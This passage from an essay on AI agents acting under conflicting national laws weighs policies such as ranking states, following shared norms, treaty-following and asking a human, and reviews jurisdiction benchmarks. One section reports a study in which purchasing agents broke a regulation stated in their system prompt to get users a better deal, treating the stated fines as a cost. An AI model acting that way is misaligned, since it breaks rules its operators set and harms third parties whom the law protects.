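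Nicole Roughan's *Authorities* (2013) deals with a deeper problem with ranking. Two authorities can both pass Raz's test and still give opposite orders, as C and D might in the variant. To choose between them, a person would have to reconsider the questions she was supposed to let them decide.

Roughan argues that authority is relative. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Authorities*, she thinks that when several authorities have a claim on the same person, each is legitimate only if it also has the right kind of relationship with the others. They might cooperate, defer to each other or keep up a less formal dialogue. One of her examples is a river in New Zealand, where the Crown and Māori bodies could each represent different values without either having to be supreme.

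*(Relative) Authority and Inter-legality* (Çapar, 2022) illustrates the idea with a ruler who serves his own people well but builds a coal-fired power plant at the edge of his territory. The smoke ruins the air of the community next door, and he closes his border to the people who flee. His own subjects begin to question his authority because of what he has done to outsiders. Similarly, C's lenient law may cause harm in D, and D's ban may keep useful warnings from people in C, so each state has to take the other into account.

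This lets a developer look at how each state treated the other's law, and not only at which side is right about privacy. In the variant, the order from C's court has a better claim to obedience if the court studied D's ban, asked whether D makes an exception for warnings about fraud, and limited the order to what the families need. The claim is weaker if the court ignored D altogether. If C and D ignore each other, Roughan's view seems to imply that neither has legitimate authority over the file. The agent would then have to weigh the harm of publishing the file against the harm of withholding it.

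The reviewer doubts that relative authority makes the choice easier. A person would have to know how the authorities treat each other and how they should. Environmental rules may need tight coordination to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient country, while religious customs may do better with informal dialogue. A single dispute can involve both. For a developer with customers in ninety countries, the relations between 4,005 pairs of countries might matter. The reviewer adds that states usually back their orders with force. A party either has an enforceable right to exploit the river or does not, so someone has to make a final decision.

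*The idea of relative authority in European and international law* (2018) suggests allocating authority according to what each body contributes to legitimacy. We could not rank C and D by democratic credentials alone, because each state's parliament answers to only one of the two people in the dispute.

### Following only the norms most states share

To avoid ranking states, a developer might have its agent follow only the rules that most of them accept. Nearly all countries forbid murder, fraud and theft, so the agent would still refuse to help with these. It would not have to follow state A's law against insulting the king, and one state's unusual law could no longer stop it from doing something everywhere.

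Under this policy, the agent would publish the file, because two of the four states allow publication without conditions and a third allows it with a licence. A state in the minority therefore can't protect even its own residents. Strictness has the opposite fault, since it lets one state forbid something to the whole world.

The result also depends on how broadly we describe each norm. In the variant, few states have a rule exactly like D's ban, and only C has ordered this publication. But most states expect people to obey court orders, and most also protect privacy in some form. Under these broader descriptions, both sides rely on shared norms, so the agent still can't tell whether to publish.

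Treaties are a more precise source of shared norms, because states have agreed on their wording. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes agents that loyally follow their principals' instructions but refuse to violate a designated treaty. States could then promise each other, for example, that their agents will not attack critical infrastructure or support coups. Building these limits into the agents would make the promise more credible and might allow inspections to be less intrusive.

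Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that treaties could be a "minimum normative common denominator" for AI systems in different countries. Because states have consented to them, treaties have more legitimacy than a code written by one company or state. Following treaties might also reduce conflicts between the domestic laws that apply to an agent whose work affects several countries. They acknowledge that outsiders may consider a treaty unjust, and that merely complying with treaties may be too low a standard.

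The proposal does little to resolve the case of the file. It covers agents that states deploy, not those of private companies and users. It also focuses on new treaties about AI and leaves compliance with other treaties to later work. Extending it to private agents and existing treaties would not help here, because C and D have no agreement about publishing files on private people. Decent countries tend not to have treaties on matters where they disagree. A treaty-following agent would still need another policy for most of its everyday work.

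The agent would also have to recognise when an action might breach the treaty. In the design that Maas and Olasunkanmi describe, the agent spends computing time reflecting on this before it acts. *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a technical gap in this design, because it assumes that an AI system can reflect on a legal issue and decide to refuse.

### Stopping to ask a human

The last policy, which is expensive, is for the agent to stop and ask a person what to do whenever states' laws differ. According to the workshop's proceedings, an agent that had to consult a lawyer on every legal question would be dramatically less efficient. If an agent's copies handled a million tasks a day and one in a thousand raised a question about conflicting laws, lawyers would have 1,000 questions to answer each day. At an hour per question, that would take 125 lawyers working eight-hour days.

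The agent also has to ask the right person. The user in C wants the file published, so she shouldn't decide whether D's ban matters. A lawyer in A may know little about D's law. A lawyer in D can explain what the ban covers, but she has no special insight into whether it should prevail over C's law. Whoever decides will need to use one of the other policies, or a mix of them.

While the agent waits, it is in effect following D's law, since it hasn't published. This is a good default in the original case because the user can still have the file next week if the lawyer approves it, but the man can't make people forget his address once it is published. A developer could reasonably use the same default for other acts that are hard to undo. Where laws merely add up, though, the agent will rarely need to ask. It can refuse if the state that forbids the act has a strong claim, and otherwise go ahead.

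In the variant, waiting is risky for both sides, because the developer may miss the court's deadline and another family may pay a deposit. But asking a person is also most useful here, because she can go back to the court. When Canada's Supreme Court upheld the order against Google, it said that Google could ask for a change if it had evidence that complying would break another country's law. D's ban is such evidence, so the developer could ask C's court to limit the order to readers in C or to leave out the man's home address. It could also ask D's authorities whether they would prosecute over a warning about fraud.

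If neither state gives way, the developer will have to break one state's law. A person at the company should decide which one, because she can explain the decision to both courts and be held responsible if she is wrong.

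## Whether an agent can tell which law applies, and what developers do now

A person at the company can choose between two conflicting laws only if the agent has noticed that both apply. Policies that don't involve a person in the decision also depend on the agent noticing, because it can't obey the strictest law, or hide the file from readers in D, unless it knows that D's law is relevant to the task. Of the five views, only the piecemeal view might let an agent act without first identifying a legal system. Even then, the agent would need to know about D's public register to understand why the ban protects the man.

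Unlike the human researcher in C, an agent starts with only the words of a request and whatever information its developer and deployer have given it.

### The clues an agent could use

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* suggests that an agent could use real-time location data, details about the user or deployer, and contracts that name a governing law to help determine which law applies. It could then look up the rules in a regularly updated database of each country's law. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts, could include rules for choosing between countries. The paper leaves open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should have authority over that choice.

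Location data would show that the user's device is in C, unless she disguises her connection. But she may only be visiting C. A Norwegian who asks for help with her tax return while travelling in Thailand probably still wants to know about Norwegian tax. And if a travel company's software passes the user's request to the agent, the agent may have only the location of the company's server.

Account details, such as a billing address, change less often and would help with the Norwegian's tax return, but they are easy to falsify if nobody checks them. A developer could require identity documents, but that would mean collecting sensitive information from millions of people, most of whom only want help with tasks like writing an email.

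A contract may name the country whose law applies, but that clause governs disputes between the parties. Suppose the user in C has accepted terms of service under A's law. An agent that applied A's law to everything she asked for would be misreading the clause. It would also be letting the developer choose its own law, since the developer wrote the terms.

None of these three clues leads to D. The agent won't learn that the man lives there until it finds his address or telephone number, so it may have to reconsider which laws apply halfway through the task. The user could also mislead it by claiming that he moved to C last year. A developer could reduce the problem by having the agent check who will be affected, and where they live, just before it publishes, sends or pays for anything, because a single check at the start would come too early.

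The legal database helps only after the agent has picked the right countries. If the agent looks up only C's privacy law, it will get an accurate answer that leaves out D's. The agent also needs the right date. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that courts must apply the version of a law in force when the events took place, and that different parts of a new statute may take effect at different times. An error in a shared database would mislead every copy of the agent that consulted it.

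The quality of the rules in a system prompt depends on who writes them. A deployer that sells files on private people, for example, could write that only C's law matters. The developer can prevent this by giving its own rules priority over the deployer's, but then it has to decide whose law counts.

### Two earlier proposals

Before AI agents were common, Svantesson hoped that AI would help people work out which laws apply to what they do online. He argued that people are badly equipped to identify all of these laws, and may be unable to find them or read the languages they are in. In 2019 he proposed an AI system that would identify the norms in a person's contextual legal system and might also reconcile them, or at least balance them sensibly where they clash. In *AI and Private International Law*, he admits that this idea enters "the territory of hype" and says we are still very far from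 achieving it.

The first half of the proposal now looks much closer to being achievable than the second. Current models can read statutes in many languages, so access and translation are less of an obstacle than they were for the woman in Canada with friends in a hundred countries. But someone would still have to tell the system how to rank the states' claims before it could balance C's law against D's.

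In *A Path Towards Legal Autonomy*, Constant, Westermann and colleagues (2024) considered a manufacturer that sells self-driving cars in France, Australia and the United States. Programming each country's traffic law into the cars before shipping them would take an enormous amount of work. They thought the cars should instead be able to learn the law of the country they are sent to. They sketched a method that uses a language model to help turn a statute into a series of questions, and a network of linked probabilities to work out the answer. Their example was a provision of the California Vehicle Code, which the car would use to decide whether it could start its engine.

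The car is an easier case than the file because its hardware, its passengers and the pedestrians it might hit are all on the same road, so it can nearly always work out from its position which traffic law to follow. In the four-state case, the servers, the user and the man are in three different countries.

### Which country a model assumes

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested what models do when a question doesn't mention a country. They wrote 60 short prompts on public rules and services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", each in English and Mandarin Chinese. They gave the prompts to seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones, under three conditions: no added instructions, an instruction to be helpful and concise, and an instruction to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator then recorded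 which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers used.

Without added instructions, the models often avoided choosing one country's rules. The American models used US rules in 29% of their answers to English prompts, and in the rest they mostly compared several countries or spoke in general terms. For prompts in Chinese, the American models used Chinese rules in 43% of their answers, and the Chinese models did so in 62%.

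When the models were told to give a single answer, they used US rules in 74.5% of answers to English prompts and China's rules in 53.3% of answers to Chinese prompts. The language of the prompt seemed to matter more than the developer's home country. Under this instruction, the Chinese models used US rules in 81% of their answers to English prompts, compared with 70% for the American models.

An agent that acts is usually in the same position as a model that must give one answer. A chatbot can explain that notice periods vary between countries, but an agent that sends a dismissal letter has to put a date in it. If the user in C writes in English, the agent might apply American law, even if the United States is not one of the four states.

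The prompts were bare phrases, and Wang and Suresh do not present them as typical of what people ask. A real request might mention a city, a currency or an employer, and an agent may be able to search the user's files for more clues. Several of the models were also small. So the percentages probably overstate how often a good agent would choose the wrong country in practice. But the study shows that a model can settle on a country without any evidence of where the user is, and write as fluently as it would with that evidence.

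Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask for the location, or say at the start which country its answer covers. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how well models answer people's questions, scores answers similarly. An answer loses credit if it presents American agencies or laws as the default when nothing in the question points to the United States, unless it says prominently that the information is American or tells the user to check local rules. If the question mentions Britain's National Health Service, the answer should use British rules.

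Both remedies work better for answers than for actions. A reader who sees that an answer covers only American law can ignore it, but labeling the file as compliant with C's law would not help the man in D. Asking the user where she is would identify C but not D.

### Matching rules to countries

Once an agent knows which countries matter, it has to get their laws right. General legal tests suggest that models have improved quickly at this. In the proceedings of the workshop on law-following AI, O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a leading set of legal tasks. They also report that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while the later model o3 earned several A+ grades. But many legal tests are tied to one jurisdiction, so they don't test whether a model can work out which jurisdiction's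 law applies.

*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared models on the laws of China, California and Germany, using 6,149 questions on 55 legal issues, from contracts to crime. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. Under Chinese law, the contract may depend on whether the child's guardian ratifies it. In California, the child may be able to cancel it. German law may require a parent or other legal representative to consent to the contract beforehand or approve it later.

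When a question named one country, the four leading closed models chose the right conclusion 97.8% to 100% of the time. They did about as well when a question covered three places and they had to pick the option that gave the correct conclusion for each. They did much worse when they had to match a conclusion to each place from a pool of possible ones. Claude Opus 4.8 got all three right in 86.9% of these questions, Qwen3.7-Max in 71.8%, GPT-5.6 in 43.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 40.5%.

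Yang and colleagues conclude that models can know several countries' rules and still attach them to the wrong country. This may be partly right, but GPT-5.6's scores are odd. It matched each place correctly about half the time and got all three right almost as often. If it had only swapped Germany's rule with China's, it would often have got California right. Instead, it usually got all three places right or all three wrong, which could mean that it had trouble with the task's format. The low scores of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are also strange because Yang and colleagues had kept only questions on which three other models, including earlier ones from the same two companies, agreed about the answer.

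That selection also makes the near-perfect scores less impressive, since it removed questions on which models disagreed. The models were much worse at citing the law than at choosing a conclusion. Even when a question named a single country, the closed models scored only about 46% to 61% on a measure of whether they cited the right legal sources. A lawyer would need those citations to check an agent's reasoning.

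An agent may summarise the law less accurately for some places than for others. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from late 2024 on 100 everyday legal problems from an online forum, presenting each problem as if it had happened in Los Angeles, London and Sydney in turn. Lawyers checked whether the models had accurately summarised the laws they cited, and the error rate varied significantly by city. These models are now old, and all three cities are in rich, English-speaking countries with a lot of law online. An agent might have more trouble with D's law if D is small and publishes its statutes in a language few people speak.

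Curran and colleagues also put each question to each model ten times and found that the less often a model repeated an answer, the more likely that answer was to be wrong. An agent could run the same check before acting and consult a lawyer if its answers varied. This would not catch a model that assumed American law all ten times.

### Finding the right court

*Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whether a model can work through a cross-border case on its own. Two graduate students in private international law wrote 60 imaginary disputes based on EU rules about which courts may hear a case. In one, two parties living in Italy have agreed to use Swedish courts, but one of them sues in Italy. The model had to determine what the court should do, classify the basis for jurisdiction, cite the relevant provisions and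 indicate whether its answer was conditional.

An answer passed if it was in the right form, obeyed some consistency rules and was compatible with the students' answer on all four points. GPT-5.6 Luna, running at low reasoning effort, passed in 40.6% of 180 runs when it had only the facts and basic instructions. Giving it relevant legal provisions raised this to 53.3%. The pass rate was 79.4% in the best version, which also used a strict output format and a program that checked for inconsistencies and allowed one revision.

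These figures measure careful form-filling as well as legal judgment. In the Italian case, the model correctly concluded that the Italian court should decline the case in favour of the Swedish one, but its answer did not match because it at first mislabelled the basis for jurisdiction. Other answers passed when they should not have. In a dispute between a French consumer and a Dutch furniture seller, experts who read the whole of one passing answer judged it unacceptable. It had reasoned that courts in Amsterdam in particular had jurisdiction because the seller was based in the Netherlands.

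The improvement from checking is still encouraging, because a developer could build similar checks into an agent. One check might reject any decision that lists a person's home country as relevant but was made without consulting that country's law. But the students did not test whether the model could find the applicable law, and the disputes they used fell under common EU rules, while the four states may have no common rules.

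Linna and Linna expect the connecting factors themselves to be the main difficulty. A retrieval system can find the regulation that refers to someone's habitual residence, but deciding where she habitually lives may take judgment. They consider splitting the work among several AI agents, with one finding the court, another finding the law and a third reviewing the result, but each would still have to interpret ambiguous rules. They are discussing AI that would help judges, who must reach a decision even when the law is unclear, whereas an agent asked to publish a file can decline or wait.

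Judges may not be a perfect standard either. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023) notes that critics of modern American choice-of-law rules often complain that they leave judges too much discretion. If two good judges could disagree about whose law governs a case, a test that accepted only one answer would mark some reasonable agents wrong.

None of these tests requires a model to identify which countries' laws apply to an action like publishing the file. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* says that tests of this ability will be critical. A useful test would reveal the affected person's country only partway through the task and include some users who lie about where they or other people are. Lawyers could then check whether the agent had noticed each legal system with a serious claim to apply, even if the lawyers disagreed about which should prevail.

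### Following the rule once the agent has it

An agent may identify the right law and then break it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants for a company. The system prompt included an environmental regulation that required suppliers to hold a certificate for large purchases, and certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. Agents broke the regulation to get the user the good deal they wanted. Okamoto and colleagues conclude that putting a rule in the system prompt is not enough to make an agent comply, and that a company choosing a model is also making a decision about compliance.

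They also found that stating the penalty can backfire, because an agent may treat the fine as a cost and decide the violation is worth it. The developer of an agent that works across borders might think it helpful to list each country's fines, but the agent could then ignore privacy laws in countries where the fines are low.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tested whether agents break EU law when users make ordinary, harmless requests. It examined how the agents used their tools as well as what they wrote. Giving them the text of the relevant regulation helped but did not guarantee compliance. The test covers only EU law, so it can't show whether the same agents would follow Brazilian law, for example, equally well. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) could show such differences, because it tested ten models in both Chinese and US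 legal contexts. Its requests for help with unlawful acts were based on court judgments from the two countries. But the researchers chose the country in advance, so the study did not test whether the models could tell which country's law applied.

A developer can also restrict an agent's tools with ordinary software. For example, the publishing tool can reject any file containing a home address in D, regardless of the model's output. This is more reliable than an instruction, but it works only for rules simple enough to program, and a filter for home addresses would let the chess results through.

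### What developers do now

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* reports that developers generally train systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to follow users' instructions, serve the developer's interests and avoid harmful behaviour. They usually do this by reference to rules the company has written, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. According to the paper, companies often choose the principles in private and with too little public input.

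The phrase "applicable laws" in the February 2025 Model Spec doesn't specify which country's laws apply or how to determine that, so a model has to rely on something else. Wang and Suresh's results suggest that it may rely on the user's language.

Companies are more specific about countries in their own legal documents. According to *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic's privacy documents have a section on Brazil's data protection law, and Meta has separate terms of service for its AI products in Brazil, with their own clauses on governing law and jurisdiction. Other developers use general wording. Mistral, a French company, groups the EU's and California's privacy laws under the heading "Applicable Data Protection Law".

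The same study found that developers refer mostly to a few jurisdictions whose laws bind them and would be risky to ignore. This is sensible for a document about what a company owes its customers, but it would be a poor guide to what an agent may do to other people, such as the man in D.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sets out what EU law requires of companies that provide agents. An agent may come under the AI Act, the GDPR and several other EU laws at once. Which ones apply depends less on how the agent works than on the field it works in, what it does to the outside world and whose rights it affects. For example, an agent that ranks job applicants falls into the AI Act's high-risk category, while one that answers customers' questions may have to meet only transparency and data protection rules. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance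 specifically on agents, so providers had to work much of this out for themselves.

Nannini and colleagues recommend twelve steps and say the basic task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements if its behaviour changes over time in ways nobody can trace. A provider could hardly keep an accurate inventory of such an agent.

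The paper covers only the EU, but the inventory would be useful elsewhere. An agent sends the same emails and publishes the same kinds of file in every country, and only the legal consequences differ. A provider with customers in ninety countries could make one list of actions and have lawyers in each country identify which ones cause trouble there. The list of affected people matters most for the four-state case. A provider that lists only users could easily miss the man in D. Listing "people whose details the agent may publish" would include him and make it clear that affected people could live anywhere.

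Of the five views, the piecemeal one is closest to current practice, with the developer sorting the rules in advance. The company decides which kinds of behaviour are harmful and trains the model to avoid them, wherever the user is. Its customer documents vary with the customer's country, which is closer to the view that the agent inherits its user's legal duties. But they set out the company's own obligations and do not specify whose law the agent should follow when it acts. The study of privacy policies suggests that companies pay attention to particular countries mainly because of legal risk.

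An agent built this way might well refuse to publish the man's home address because its developer considers that harmful everywhere, without ever learning that D has a law against it. The approach works less well for rules that nobody could guess by thinking about harm, such as how long B's inspectors want records kept or what a lender in France must tell its customers. To follow those rules, the agent has to know which country's law applies.
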